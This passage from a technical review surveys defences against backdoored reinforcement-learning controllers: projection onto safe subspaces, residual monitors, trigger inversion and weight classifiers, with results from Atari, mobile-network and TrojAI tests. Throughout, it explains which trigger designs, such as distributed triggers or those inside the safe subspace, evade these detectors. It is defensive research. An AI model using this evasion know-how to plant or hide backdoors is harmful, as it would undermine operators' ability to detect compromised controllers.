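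The method also needs strongly correlated sensors. In the plant with 100 independent sensors, every direction has the same variance, so there is no safe subspace. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the direction that averages all the sensors has a variance of 10.9, compared with 0.9 in every direction perpendicular to it. Keeping only that direction would erase the trigger that raises half the sensors and lowers the other half, but would let the uniform shift through. It would also remove 89% of the clean variation, leaving the policy with little more than the plant's average reading. The whitened energy test uses the same covariance matrix but removes nothing from the controller's input.

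### The Atari tests

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger sets an unused byte, which is otherwise always zero, to 255. In Breakout, the policy reads four successive screens of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the trigger is a small square in the top left corner. With enough clean data, the sanitised policies performed as well under attack as the original policies did when not attacked. This required at most a few dozen clean states in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout.

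Both triggers change numbers that stay constant in clean play. To choose d, Bharti and colleagues kept every direction whose variance was at least 10⁻¹⁰, which in effect discarded only directions in which clean data do not vary. This left 24 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout. Performance fell when they kept too many directions or too few. In a plant with noisy sensors, every direction has a variance above 10⁻¹⁰, so the same rule would keep them all and the projection would leave the input unchanged. The user would have to set a higher cutoff and lose some genuine information.

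In 2024, Vyas and colleagues repeated the Breakout test with two triggers: the white square and the missing tile described earlier. They describe the square as 3 × 3 pixels, although Bharti and colleagues give 6 × 6. Projection removed the square, and the agent's score recovered. The missing tile was still visible after projection, and the score stayed low however many clean samples they used. They also varied the number of kept directions up to 28,000 and saw only a minor improvement above 25,000.

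Vyas and colleagues conclude that the missing tile lies inside the safe subspace. This is probably because the ball knocks out tiles in ordinary play, so the pixels there vary, while those in the corner never do. The safe subspace contains every screen that can be made by adding and subtracting ordinary screens, including many that the game could never show, so a trigger can be impossible in normal operation and still pass. Each of these triggers changes a small group of pixels, so neither is distributed, but they differ in orientation as the triggers in the flow example do.

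A rerun in *BehaviorGuard* found a different problem. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | Clean, no defence | Clean, projected | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

In Breakout and Seaquest, the projected policies scored about the same with and without the trigger, so the projection removed most of the trigger's effect. But it also lowered the normal score by 46% to 61% in the three games. The paper attributes this loss to projecting every state, but too little calibration data could also be responsible. In a timing test, the defence was calibrated on ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 highly correlated screens, whereas Bharti and colleagues used up to 36,864. If the scores come from the same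 calibration, the estimated subspace may have missed directions that the policy needed.

Projection was also slow, raising the time for 1,000 episodes from about 14 minutes to 77. Vyas and colleagues report a running time of several days, longer than it took to train their agent. Projecting one state with the full matrix takes about 800 million multiplications when the state has 28,224 variables, but only 10,000 when it has 100 sensor readings, so speed shouldn't be a problem in most plants.

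Robot and pendulum tasks have states closer to a plant's, and Li and colleagues report that their triggers largely withstood existing defences in those tasks. These states also have so few variables that there are few directions to discard.

### A test on mobile network telemetry

The most relevant test for people who run plants comes from mobile networks. Open radio access networks let operators install control programs from outside vendors, which read network measurements and make decisions on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to a second. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applied projection to one such program that had been backdoored. The program reads eight measurements over the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The measurements are the data rate, block error rate and coding index in both transmission directions, plus received signal power and signal-to-noise ratio.

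The safe subspace has 20 dimensions and was estimated from 2,048 clean states. Projecting onto this subspace also works as a monitor. The part of the state that the projection removes is called the residual, and the monitor raises an alarm when the residual's length exceeds its 99th percentile in clean data.

The backdoors were implanted with four published attack methods. TrojDRL alters observations and rewards throughout training episodes, while BadRL alters them only at the steps where the choice of action matters most. SleeperNets changes rewards after an episode ends, and Q-Incept inserts invented experiences into the training memory. Each trigger makes the network look worse than it is, with lower data rates, more errors and lower coding indices.

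In the main experiment, the attacks cut the average return from around 0.17 to about −4.7 in most cases. Projection recovered 100% of the loss for all four methods, and the residual monitor had an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00. However, Uddin and colleagues had first removed the part of each trigger that lay inside the safe subspace, both in training and in testing, so projection was certain to erase the rest. The result confirms that the algebra works on real measurements, but it doesn't show how often an attacker's trigger would have no part inside the safe subspace.

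The task also makes recovery easy. The controller has only two actions, one defined as harmless and the other as harmful, so it could ignore its input and still do well on clean data. Most of the measured loss is a fixed penalty of 0.12 per step for choosing the harmful action, which adds up to about 4.7 over 50 steps after discounting. Without the penalty, the return under attack was only −0.16. This test could not show how much performance a controller that has to track changing conditions would lose when a projection reduces its input from 160 dimensions to 20, and that loss might be large.

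Two further results suggest that the controller needed little of its input. Recovery stayed at 100% when the calibration set shrank to eight clean states (the paper also calls them episodes), which can span at most seven directions around their mean. It also stayed at 100% when triggers contaminated 10% of the calibration data, even though the resulting subspace was on average 79 degrees from the clean one.

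### When the trigger lies inside the safe subspace

Uddin and colleagues then repeated the test with the complete triggers. They measured how much of each trigger lies outside the safe subspace with the ratio

η = length of the part outside / length of the whole trigger

η is called an energy fraction, but it is a ratio of lengths, and energy usually means squared length. Projection leaves a trigger with √(1 − η²) of its original length, so a trigger with η = 67% keeps 74%. The table includes the percentage of length kept, calculated from the published values of η.

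| Attack | η | Trigger length left after projection | Lost return recovered by projection | Lost return recovered by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

Recovery drops sharply as more of the trigger gets through. Uddin and colleagues call η the sole predictor of recovery, but four attacks are too few to establish that. BadRL also did less initial damage, reducing the return to −2.2, while the other attacks reduced it to −4.6 or lower. The paper gives the recovery for SleeperNets as 22.1% in one table and 7.5% in another. η also doesn't measure the trigger's absolute size, since doubling a trigger doubles the part that reaches the policy but leaves η unchanged.

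The calibration data mattered more in this test. When 10% of the calibration data contained triggers, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to 0%, because the estimated safe subspace then included the trigger's direction. Calibrating on live data could therefore cause the defence to preserve the trigger.

The residual monitor also failed. Its AUC was 0.62 for SleeperNets, 0.52 for Q-Incept and 0.53 for TrojDRL, barely better than guessing. Triggered inputs often had smaller residuals than clean ones, because the false readings contained less of the irregular variation that the projection removes. A monitor that flags only large residuals will miss such a trigger, however strong it is.

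A small neural network, by contrast, separated clean from triggered inputs with an AUC of 1.00 for all four attacks. Uddin and colleagues take this as evidence that a nonlinear method can detect what a linear one can't. But the network also had the advantage of features designed for the task, such as ratios between measurements and checks of physical consistency. It had also trained on labelled examples of the same attack, because they evaluated it by cross-validation over episodes, training it on clean and triggered inputs from some episodes and testing it on the others.

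An operator who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. The perfect score shows that the measurements contain enough information to reveal the attack, but not that a defender could find it without help. It also doesn't show that the detector has to be nonlinear. The triggers always push the same measurements in the same directions, so a linear classifier trained on the same labels, which would work much like a matched filter, might also have done well. Uddin and colleagues don't report that comparison or a test based on the Mahalanobis distance, which would count unusual deviations inside the safe subspace as well as outside it.

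The autoencoder is more relevant to an operator because it trained only on clean inputs. It is a neural network that compresses each input to 24 numbers and then rebuilds all 160 from them. Unlike a projection, which can only keep or discard directions, it can represent curved relationships between the measurements. Passing the controller's input through the autoencoder recovered at least 94.7% of the lost return for every attack, including the three that projection handled badly.

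Rebuilding the input also loses some of its normal variation. On clean data with a variance of 1 per variable, the autoencoder's mean squared error was 0.124, a loss of about an eighth. That is acceptable for a controller with two actions, but may not be for one that has to make fine adjustments. The triggers were also not designed to survive the autoencoder, and an attacker who expected one could look for combinations of readings that it rebuilds accurately.

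## Searching the model for its trigger

The weights of a backdoored policy contain information about the trigger's direction that monitors and sanitisers don't have. A defender who has the model before deployment can use trigger inversion to search for that direction. The defender doesn't need examples of the trigger, but does need a way to recognise misbehaviour and some reason to think a clean model would have reacted differently.

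### One search for each output

Trigger inversion began with *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a defence for image classifiers. Suppose a trigger of size |T| makes a classifier assign any image to label t. The smallest change that sends every image to t then can't be larger than |T|. Wang and colleagues also assume that the trigger is much smaller than the change needed to send every image to any other label. If δᵢ is the smallest change that works for label i, the two conditions are

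δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other label i

The left part holds for any trigger that works on all inputs. The right part is an assumption, and the detector depends on it.

The defender runs a separate search for each label. It looks for the mask m and the trigger values Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f((1 − m)∘x + m∘Δ)) + λ(m₁ + … + m_d)

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the network and ℓ measures how far its output is from label t. The mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, which lets gradient descent adjust them. The second term, an L1 penalty, charges for the total size of the mask. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the change works on more than 99% of the clean images.

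The defender then compares the mask sizes across labels. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is the difference between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median distance of all the sizes from their median). The factor 1.4826 makes this deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. If the index is above 2, the defender flags the label as the target of a backdoor.

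All six backdoored models in the original tests had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The planted triggers covered about 1% of the image in four models and 7% in the other two. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. Searching every label of that model took 5.2 hours, and the larger models would have needed up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore stop most searches early and complete only those whose masks already look small. This shortcut would risk missing a trigger that isn't small.

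The outlier test is unreliable for controllers that choose between only a few actions. Qiu, Ma and colleagues prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) that the index is always 0.67 when there are two outputs. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826. The mobile-network program in the previous section had two actions, so it would always have passed the test. The test is little better with three outputs, because the index can be high even when the masks are similar in size. If the sizes are 20, 24 and 25, the smallest mask has an index of 2.7 because the other two are so close together.

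Qiu and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse on four deep image networks, each trained on two data sets, with a simple trigger covering 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse separated the clean model from the backdoored one in one of the eight cases. It flagged both models in two cases and neither in the other five. The networks had 19 to 152 layers, and the method did worse on the deeper ones. Controllers for robots and plants are often much shallower, so this failure may matter less for them than the method's failure on models with few outputs.

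Another method they tested, ABS, looks for individual neurons that can switch the output, then searches for an input that activates them. It does not need the trigger to be small, and in the toy plant it might even suit a distributed trigger, because a single first-layer unit adds up all the shifts. But ABS failed to detect a backdoor created by poisoning 11% of the training data, although the trigger worked nearly 100% of the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that backdoors are rarely confined to one or a few neurons.

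### Small substitutes for a large trigger

The size test may still detect a distributed trigger, because a search can return any change that sets off the backdoor, not only the trigger that the attacker planted. The planted trigger in the toy plant changes all 100 sensors, so |T| is as large as possible and the size test would not flag it. But some of the other changes that set off the backdoor are much smaller.

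The backdoor in the toy plant fires when the readout passes 4.75, and each sensor has a weight of 0.1. Fixing a sensor at the top of its normal range, three standard deviations above its mean, raises the average readout by 0.3. Fixing sixteen sensors this way raises the average to 4.8, which sets off the backdoor on about half of clean readings. Reaching Neural Cleanse's target of 99% takes 23 sensors. The next table shows how the number of sensors needed depends on how far the search is allowed to move each one.

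| Fixed value, in standard deviations above the mean | Sensors needed to bring the average readout past 4.75 | Sensors needed to fire on 99% of clean readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (as in the planted trigger) | 68 | 82 |
| 1 | 48 | 62 |
| 3 | 16 | 23 |
| 10 (far outside the normal range) | 5 | 7 |

The search found such substitutes in the original experiments. In both models with triggers covering 7% of the image, it found a much smaller pattern in a different place.

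| Model | Size of planted mask | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (square trigger) | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces (watermark trigger) | 3,598 | 574 |

Every recovered trigger worked on at least 97.5% of images. Wang and colleagues attribute the two largest reductions to the attacker's method of building those backdoors, which tied the trigger to particular internal neurons and left the model sensitive to a wider range of patterns.

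TrojAI's testers found a case closer to a distributed trigger when they optimised small patches to fool models that recognise traffic signs. In one trojaned model, the trigger was a colour filter over the background, and a patch on the sign had the same effect.

A substitute of 16 or 23 sensors exposes the backdoor only if a clean controller needs a much larger change to reach any of its actions, which is far from certain. Suppose the toy controller also has a legitimate rule that shuts off the heater when four temperature sensors are jointly high. The rule has a weight of 0.5 on each sensor and the same threshold of 4.75. Fixing all four at three standard deviations gives a readout of 6, so the heater shuts off every time. This normal safety function needs a mask of only four sensors, so it would rank as more suspicious than the backdoor on the size test. If the backdoor also shuts off the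 heater, the search would probably return the four-sensor change and miss the backdoor.

The L1 penalty does not distinguish spread from compact changes here either. Because all the backdoor's weights are equal, each unit of mask moves the average readout by 0.3, whether it is on one sensor or divided among many. Sixteen entries of 1 and 100 entries of 0.16 both total 16, so the defender can't tell from the size of the recovered mask how widely the attacker spread the trigger.

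### A penalty that allows many small changes

One repair is to penalise the Mahalanobis length of the change instead of the size of the mask. The search can then move many sensors slightly with little penalty. In the toy plant, the shortest added offset that fires the backdoor on 99% of clean readings raises every sensor by 0.71 standard deviations. This offset is almost exactly the planted trigger, so the repaired search recovers the right direction.

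However, the length doesn't show that the direction belongs to a backdoor. Suppose an action normally occurs in a share p of clean readings, and let z(p) be the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For normally distributed readings, an added offset that makes the action occur 99% of the time must have a length of at least

z(p) + 2.33

Like the earlier limit on activation rates, this one holds for a policy of any depth. For a backdoor that misfires on one clean reading in a million, the limit is 4.75 + 2.33, or about 7.1. A legitimate action that occurs once in 1,000 readings and depends on a linear readout needs only 3.09 + 2.33, or about 5.4. A backdoor that almost never fires by accident is therefore further from normal operation than the controller's legitimate rare actions, so a test for unusually short changes would flag those actions instead of the backdoor.

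The size test works better on images because it measures size in pixels instead of standard deviations. A white square in the corner of a handwritten digit covers few pixels, but those pixels are almost always black, so the change is very large relative to normal variation. The two measures don't differ in this way for standardised sensors with similar noise. They do differ in a plant wherever some combination of readings hardly varies, such as the difference between two displays of the same pressure. A search that measures changes in physical units could find a small trigger there, while one that penalises Mahalanobis length would avoid that direction.

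### Natural trojans in clean models

Neural networks trained without a backdoor also have weaknesses that nobody planted. A single faint pattern can make an ordinary image classifier mislabel most of the pictures it is added to. A search that allows many small changes is well suited to finding such patterns, which look like triggers.

TrojAI's testers studied these natural trojans, which they prefer to call natural vulnerabilities because "trojan" implies intent. They began with clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these models made up between 4% and 14% of all clean models. They tended to have stronger adversarial training, though not in every round. In adversarial training, developers train a model on altered inputs to make it more resistant to them. In one round, half of the misjudged models came from one of 11 data sets.

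The testers then searched the traffic-sign models for natural triggers. For each model, they optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, and repeated each search five times. Large patches fooled both clean and trojaned models. Small patches on the sign, which had the same form as the real triggers, fooled some trojaned models more than 80% of the time. When the sign belonged to a class with a planted trigger, 73% of the successful small patches on it made the model predict the attacker's chosen label, so the search had in effect recovered the trigger.

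After the testers set aside these recovered triggers, clean and trojaned models gave similar results. No remaining patch of that form worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The testers concluded that natural vulnerabilities had not distorted the competition's scores. This is encouraging for compact triggers but provides little evidence about distributed ones, because the testers looked only at patches. They did so because the models had already been trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image.

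Ordinary operating conditions can also expose a weakness. The testers trained a classifier of satellite images and compared its error rates across times of day, regions and amounts of cloud. Its error rate on military facilities differed by 14.3 standard errors between images taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and all others. They reported the most extreme of many time windows, which exaggerates such figures, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce one this large. A clean plant controller might similarly do badly at an unusual but legitimate combination of load and temperature, and a search restricted to normal readings could return that combination.

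One remedy is to compare a recovered trigger with the natural differences between outputs. A TrojAI team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed Ex-Ray to do this. It first finds the internal features that distinguish two classes in clean data. If the recovered trigger changes mainly those features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. The team reports that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%. An equivalent method for a controller would check whether the trigger makes the input resemble states in which the controller normally takes that action. This would clear the four-sensor heater rule, but it could also clear a distributed trigger that follows the plant's common drift.

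### Searching for harm instead of a target label

A controller with continuous actions has no list of labels to search through. The defender could divide each actuator's range into steps and treat every combination as a label, but ten steps on each of eight motors would give 100 million combinations. Two methods for reinforcement learning instead search for changes that affect the reward.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that compete in pairs. The trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent, after which the backdoored robot falls or stops competing properly. The defender doesn't know the trigger sequence or its length and can't see the robot's parameters, but can run the robot in its environment and record its rewards.

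PolicyCleanse trains a second policy to play the opponent, and rewards it whenever the suspect robot does badly. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game. It then stays passive for 50 more while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards, because a backdoored robot takes time to fail. In games between human-like robots, a fall counts as a successful trigger. In the game between four-legged robots, a trigger counts only if the loss of reward is an outlier compared with 500 runs against a passive opponent, with an anomaly index of at least 4.

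The search was tested on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of robot and game. It found no triggers in the clean agents. In backdoored agents, the share of random starting conditions that led to a trigger within 2,000 training iterations was at least 11.6% for the four-legged robots and 36.6% for the human-like ones. Guo and colleagues report that three starting conditions were enough to detect every backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 11.6%. If the searches were independent, at least one of three would find a trigger only 31% of the time at that rate, and a defender would need 38 searches for a 99% chance. The lower figure may come from the weaker backdoors in the study, which made robots stand still or move at random when triggered.

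PolicyCleanse doesn't penalize large triggers, so spreading a trigger over many state variables doesn't by itself prevent the search from finding it. The human-like robots observe 380 or 395 numbers, and the opponent's movements can change many of them at once. Every observation the search produces is also physically possible, because an opponent in the simulator has caused it. A defender could adapt this search to a plant by training a second policy to vary the load, the inflows and the outside temperature. The search would then cover triggers an attacker can cause physically, but not false sensor signals that no physical disturbance could produce.

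The search still relies on clean controllers being hard to disrupt. A long enough search with strong enough disturbances would make any plant controller fail, so the defender would have to decide which disturbances a good controller should withstand. The search also relies on the backdoor causing lasting failure. One bad valve command might barely reduce the reward over the next 50 steps, even if it was all the attacker needed.

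Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, use the estimates of future reward from the agent's value network. An attacker who rewards the agent for bad actions in triggered states also teaches the value network to expect high rewards there. BIRD searches for a change to the state that makes the value estimate as high as possible. It then applies the change in a clean environment and measures how the actual reward responds:

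φ = (average reward with the change − average reward without it) / largest possible difference in reward

A backdoored agent predicts that it will do well but does badly, so φ is close to −1. BIRD flags the agent if φ is −0.9 or lower. The search works with continuous actions because it doesn't require knowing which action the attacker chose.

Chen and colleagues compared this test with one based on the number of changed inputs, applying both to the same recovered changes. Each task had five backdoored and five clean policies. The F1 score combines the share of backdoored policies that a test flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect test scores 1.

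| Task | Type of trigger | F1 with the reward test | F1 with the size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert (Atari game) | Image patch | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| StarCraft team (trained with the COMA algorithm) | Change to observations | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (simulated robots) | Opponent's movements | 0.667 | 0.263 |

The comparison exaggerates the weakness of the size test. A high enough size threshold would flag all ten policies and score 0.667. Chen and colleagues say they tuned the threshold and report the best result, so the size test should have scored at least that much. BIRD's result on the robot task is also no better than flagging every policy. BIRD does much better on the other two tasks, but with ten policies a single mistake changes the score noticeably.

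BIRD's search depends on a trigger's size, although its final test does not. The search has one penalty for changing many inputs and another for differences between neighbouring inputs, because known triggers for these agents were solid patches. In a list of sensor readings, however, neighbours may be unrelated. The uniform shift in the toy plant would avoid the second penalty, but the trigger that raises half the sensors and lowers the others would incur a penalty that depends on the order in which the engineers listed the sensors. Chen and colleagues varied the patch from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels and its shape from a square to a circle or triangle, and the F1 scores stayed between 0.83 and 1. They did not try a trigger spread thinly over the whole input.

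In a plant, the search could also raise a false alarm by finding an offset that makes a cold tank appear to be at its target temperature. This offset would raise a clean controller's value estimate, and the controller would then leave the heater off and lose reward. Chen and colleagues argue that a change found in a clean agent should improve its actions or make little difference, but that argument is weaker when the agent's job is to correct the readings that the search alters.

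A substitute for the real trigger can reveal a backdoor, but retraining agents against it may not remove the backdoor. Chen and colleagues retrained backdoored agents to behave well when the recovered change was present, then tested them with the attacker's trigger. On the StarCraft task, the retrained team still won only 6.7% of games. When they also reset the neurons that responded most strongly to the recovered change, the team won 90.7%.

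### Searching inside the network

In the toy plant, a compact and a distributed trigger of the same length look very different in the sensor readings but have the same effect on the readout. A method that searches internal features instead of inputs can use this shared effect. FeatureRE, which the Purdue and Massachusetts team presented at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, builds on the observation that triggered inputs share certain values in a hidden layer, whatever the original image was. These values define a hyperplane, a flat region of the space of hidden activations. FeatureRE searches for a transformation that moves clean images into such a region, and the transformation is allowed to change every pixel.

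The team reports a detection accuracy of 93% on several image data sets, including triggers that warp or restyle the whole picture. After the team used the recovered triggers to repair the models, the original triggers worked on only 0.26% of images. A later method, UNICORN, also searches for ways to transform the input, such as converting an image to frequencies, and for a small change to the transformed version. Across eight attacks and nine network designs, its recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images. This shows that the search can find changes that activate a backdoor, but it doesn't show how often the search would find equally effective changes in clean models.

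In a third example, the trigger is split between two kinds of input. In models that answer questions about pictures, an attacker can make the backdoor fire only when the picture and the question each contain part of the trigger. Searching both inputs together, using extracted features instead of pixels for the picture, raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. A plant defender who searches pressures, flows and temperatures separately could likewise miss a trigger that needs all three.

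Feature-space methods are the most promising form of inversion for distributed triggers because they don't require the trigger to be a small change to the inputs. Analysts still have to tell a backdoor from a legitimate function, since the heater rule in the toy plant also produces a distinctive internal feature and the same search would find it. None of these results come from a controller that reads sensors.

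### What TrojAI learned about inversion

Trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of TrojAI's rounds. The best AUC its teams reported for inversion ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 in image classification, from 0.92 to 0.95 in language tasks before the large language models, and from 0.93 to 0.96 in object detection. It was 0.99 for Android app classifiers but only 0.71 for network traffic classifiers.

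For reinforcement learning, TrojAI lists an AUC of 1.00 for inversion in two of the lava rounds, but these results don't show that a search can recover triggers from controllers. Instead of reconstructing a trigger, the detector that the team describes for these rounds measured how sensitive each agent's outputs were to small changes in clean states, then passed these measurements to a classifier trained on known clean and trojaned agents.

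Much of the improvement in image inversion came from assuming more about the trigger's shape. TopoTrigger favours triggers made of a few connected pieces. ODSCAN restricts the search to polygons, and its detection accuracy on object detectors averaged 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. Such assumptions are reasonable when an attacker must attach a sticker to an object, but they steer the search away from distributed triggers. In the traffic-sign round, the teams mostly used inversion for polygons and found the colour filters by other means.

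According to TrojAI's own assessment, inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space. It can work poorly when several triggers share a target or when a trigger resembles normal data. The toy plant's uniform shift resembles normal data when the noise is correlated.

A team from Indiana University analysed what makes a backdoor detectable in principle. It compared two distributions over inputs and outputs, one for the task that the model should perform and one for the task that the backdoored model has learned. Let B be the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and P(B) the probability of such an input in clean operation. The total variation distance between the two tasks then lies between

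(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) P(B) and (β/Z) P(B)

Here β measures how heavily triggered inputs were over-represented in training, and κ measures how much rarer triggered inputs are than their originals in clean data. Δ measures how different the model's outputs are on triggered inputs, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The result applies when κβ is at least 1.

The number of changed variables does not appear in these bounds, so spreading a trigger across more variables affects them only through the other quantities, mainly how rare the triggered inputs are. A trigger that resembles normal operation has a smaller κ, which lowers the guaranteed distance. A trigger that still works when slightly altered fires on more inputs, which raises both P(B) and the distance. The bounds describe how different the two tasks are, but a particular detector may find only a small part of that difference.

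In general, the more noise a trigger can withstand, the more gradually the model's response builds up around it, and the more easily a gradient search can find it.

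## Inspecting weights and activations

Trigger inversion requires running a suspect policy many times. A defender with access to the network can also inspect its weights and activations. How much the defender can learn from them depends on where the policy stores its response to the trigger.

### What a trigger leaves in the first layer

The first layer of a policy is a matrix with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each sensor. The norm of a column, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, measures how strongly the layer responds to the column's sensor. The leading singular value is the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a change in any combination of sensor readings.

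For example, a layer might have four sensor inputs and five hidden units. Four of the units each pass on one sensor's value with a weight of 1. The fifth is either idle or used by a backdoor.

| Fifth unit | Its weights | Column norms | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Compact trigger | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2.24, 1, 1, 1 | 2.24, 1, 1, 1 |
| Distributed trigger | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 | 2.24, 1, 1, 1 |

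Both backdoor units have weight vectors of length 2, so the leading singular value is √(1 + 2²) = 2.24 in each case. The compact trigger also more than doubles the norm of one column, so a defender can see which sensor is involved. The distributed trigger raises all four column norms equally, so no sensor stands out. With 100 sensors, a weight vector of length 2 puts a weight of only 0.2 on each sensor, and every column norm is 1.02. The leading singular value is still 2.24, and the trigger's direction is the combination of sensors that the layer amplifies most.

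Ordinary control weights are less regular and can hide that direction. Suppose the policy in the 100-sensor toy plant has 100 hidden units, and 99 of them have random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical column norm is then 1, and few exceed 1.2. The leading singular value is about 0.1 × (√100 + √100) = 2, because random weights by chance amplify some directions much more than others.

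The last unit is the backdoor from the earlier sections, with a weight of 0.1 on every sensor. These weights are of ordinary size, barely change any column norm, and leave the leading singular value at about 2. By a standard result for random matrices, the leading singular value would rise noticeably only if the weights exceeded about 0.14. Weights of 0.2 would raise it to 2.3, but they would also make the unit's row twice as long as the others, unless training had spread the backdoor across several units. The compact version has a single weight of 1, ten times the typical size, which raises one column norm to 1.4.

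A defender who guessed that the trigger raises every sensor could add up the weights in each row. The backdoor unit's sum is 10, while the sums of random rows have a standard deviation of 1. But if the trigger raises some sensors and lowers others, the defender has to guess which, and 100 sensors allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

Legitimate functions also produce large weights and singular values. The heater rule from the previous section, with weights of 0.5 on four sensors, would look more suspicious than the distributed backdoor in a search for large weights. Many controllers also respond strongly to the plant's overall load, which moves most sensors together. If that response alone produces a singular value of about 4.25, a backdoor with a value of 2.3 ranks below it. A trigger that follows this shared movement is even harder to find, because the controller already has strong weights in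 that direction. A backdoor unit with weights of 0.2 would raise the largest singular value only from about 4.25 to 4.7.

These comparisons also assume standardised inputs. In the five-sensor tank, the standard deviation is 0.05 m for the level and 2 °C for the temperature. A network that takes unstandardised readings therefore needs weights 40 times larger on the level to respond equally to a one-standard-deviation change in either. A backdoor may also leave no trace in the first layer, because a later layer can compute the trigger's direction by combining the outputs of ordinary units.

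### Classifiers trained on the weights of other models

There is no general threshold at which a norm or singular value makes a network suspicious, so most weight-analysis methods learn to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones using models whose status is already known.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, first tested the idea that a backdoored model should have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. They compared the average Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights in a layer) of clean and backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI. The norms overlapped so much that a threshold was right only half the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 64% of the time when it used each layer's norm separately. The layer norms therefore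 contain some information about the backdoor, but backdoored models did not have clearly larger weights on average.

Their own method uses individual weights and compares only models with the same architecture. It first ranks the network's tensors (arrays that each hold one set of weights or biases) by how well each separates clean from backdoored models in held-out examples, and keeps the best 25. Within these tensors, it keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUCs for separating the two groups are furthest from 0.5. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the 1,000 values into a probability that the model is backdoored.

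To make the models easier to compare, the method divides each tensor by its standard deviation and, if all the models started from the same pretrained network, subtracts that network's weights.

Another problem is that hidden units have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes, but it changes the role of the weight at a given position. Huster and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting the weights within each tensor by value. On four sets of image classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, from 0.71 to 1.00 and from 0.44 to 0.90 in three sets, and left it at 1.00 in the fourth.

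Sorting the weights discards which sensor and unit each one connects. In the toy plant, the sorted list would still show the compact unit's weight of 1, but the distributed unit's 100 weights of 0.1 would be hard to pick out from 10,000 weights of similar size. Singular values do not depend on the order of the units and would preserve a shared direction if it is strong enough, and several TrojAI teams used them as features. According to Reese and colleagues, the team from the research institute ICSI trained random forests and similar classifiers on singular values combined with simpler statistics, such as each layer's mean, extremes and norms.

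All these methods need a library of labelled models. Sorted linear classification generally needed about 50 training models on the image sets just described, although 20 were enough in a simpler experiment. A plant operator would have to train dozens of clean and backdoored controllers for the same task, and an operator who can do that has less reason to buy one from someone else.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, developed a test that relies less on labelled examples. When a trigger sends every input to one class, the final layer tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights for that class. The team sums the final-layer weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, which checks for a single outlier in a small sample. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in these sums differs between architectures, so a labelled library still helps to set the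 threshold. The test is hard to apply to continuous control, where each row of the final layer drives a different actuator, so the rows may differ even without a backdoor. A backdoor might also lower an actuator's command, which would not require large positive weights.

### Scores on reinforcement-learning agents

Weight analysis did well on TrojAI's two lava environments. The next table gives AUC for linear weight classification, for the ICSI team's weight statistics, and for all the detectors that met a minimum standard in an analysis by TrojAI's testers.

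| Environment | Linear weight classification | Weight statistics | Average of qualifying detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 1.00 | 0.99 | – |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Colorful Memory | – | – | 0.95 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium (lidar car) | – | – | 0.95 |

The ICSI team's method processed all the LavaWorld models in about ten minutes. The team had 238 labelled agents for training the linear classifier in LavaWorld and 222 in Randomized LavaWorld. Sorting made little difference in either environment, even though the agents had started from random weights and sorting had helped image classifiers most when they started that way.

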